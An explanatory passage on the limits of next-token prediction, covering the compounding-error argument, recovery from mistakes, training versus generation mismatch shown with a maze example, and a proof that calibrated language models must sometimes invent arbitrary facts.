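A model that writes a long answer has to predict its own next token thousands of times. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this dooms models that generate text one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of acceptable answers, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is

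(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

This argument, like the earlier comparison with a chip factory, assumes that the model can never recover from an error. Suppose instead that it has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 10% chance of recovering at each token. Its chance of being on track then levels off at about 91%, however long the answer. The error rate also varies, because most tokens are easy and mistakes cluster around a few difficult decisions. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens and still reach the right answer, which would be almost impossible with a constant 1% chance of irreversible failure at each token.

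Writing one token at a time leads to accumulating errors only if the predictor is imperfect. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a perfect predictor that wrote this way would produce every text exactly as often as it occurs in reality.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* argues that critics often confuse this problem with a different one that arises in training, when the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have chosen differently. For example, a maze might have five corridors leading from the entrance, each 50 steps long with no further turnings. A model that guesses the corridor and then follows it has an average loss of only 0.03 nats per step, because the training text always puts it in the right corridor after the first step. When it has to choose every step itself, it reaches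 the exit one time in five. Recovering from mistakes wouldn't help much here unless the model could go back to the entrance.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

Even very accurate probabilities don't guarantee true statements. A good predictor should be calibrated, which means that events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. In 2023, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated language model must sometimes invent facts.

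Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as where a particular person had lunch last Tuesday. Suppose 20% of such statements in the training text appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical rule, about 20% of such statements in new text will be new to the model. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%, but it can't tell which of them are true. If there are 100 equally plausible restaurants for each lunch, 99% of that probability goes to lunches that never happened, so about a fifth of the lunches the model writes about will be made up.

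As a predictor, the model correctly gives a high probability to the next statement being new to it, and spreads that probability over the possibilities. The falsehood appears when someone picks one of those possibilities and reads it as a claim. More training text helps only as far as it makes one-off facts rarer. The proof doesn't cover facts that appear many times or follow from a rule, like sums.

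Developers can reduce made-up details by training the model to say that it doesn't know, or by letting it look up the answer. The first method makes it worse at predicting the original text, because people writing about their own lives rarely say they don't know basic details, such as where they ate lunch.
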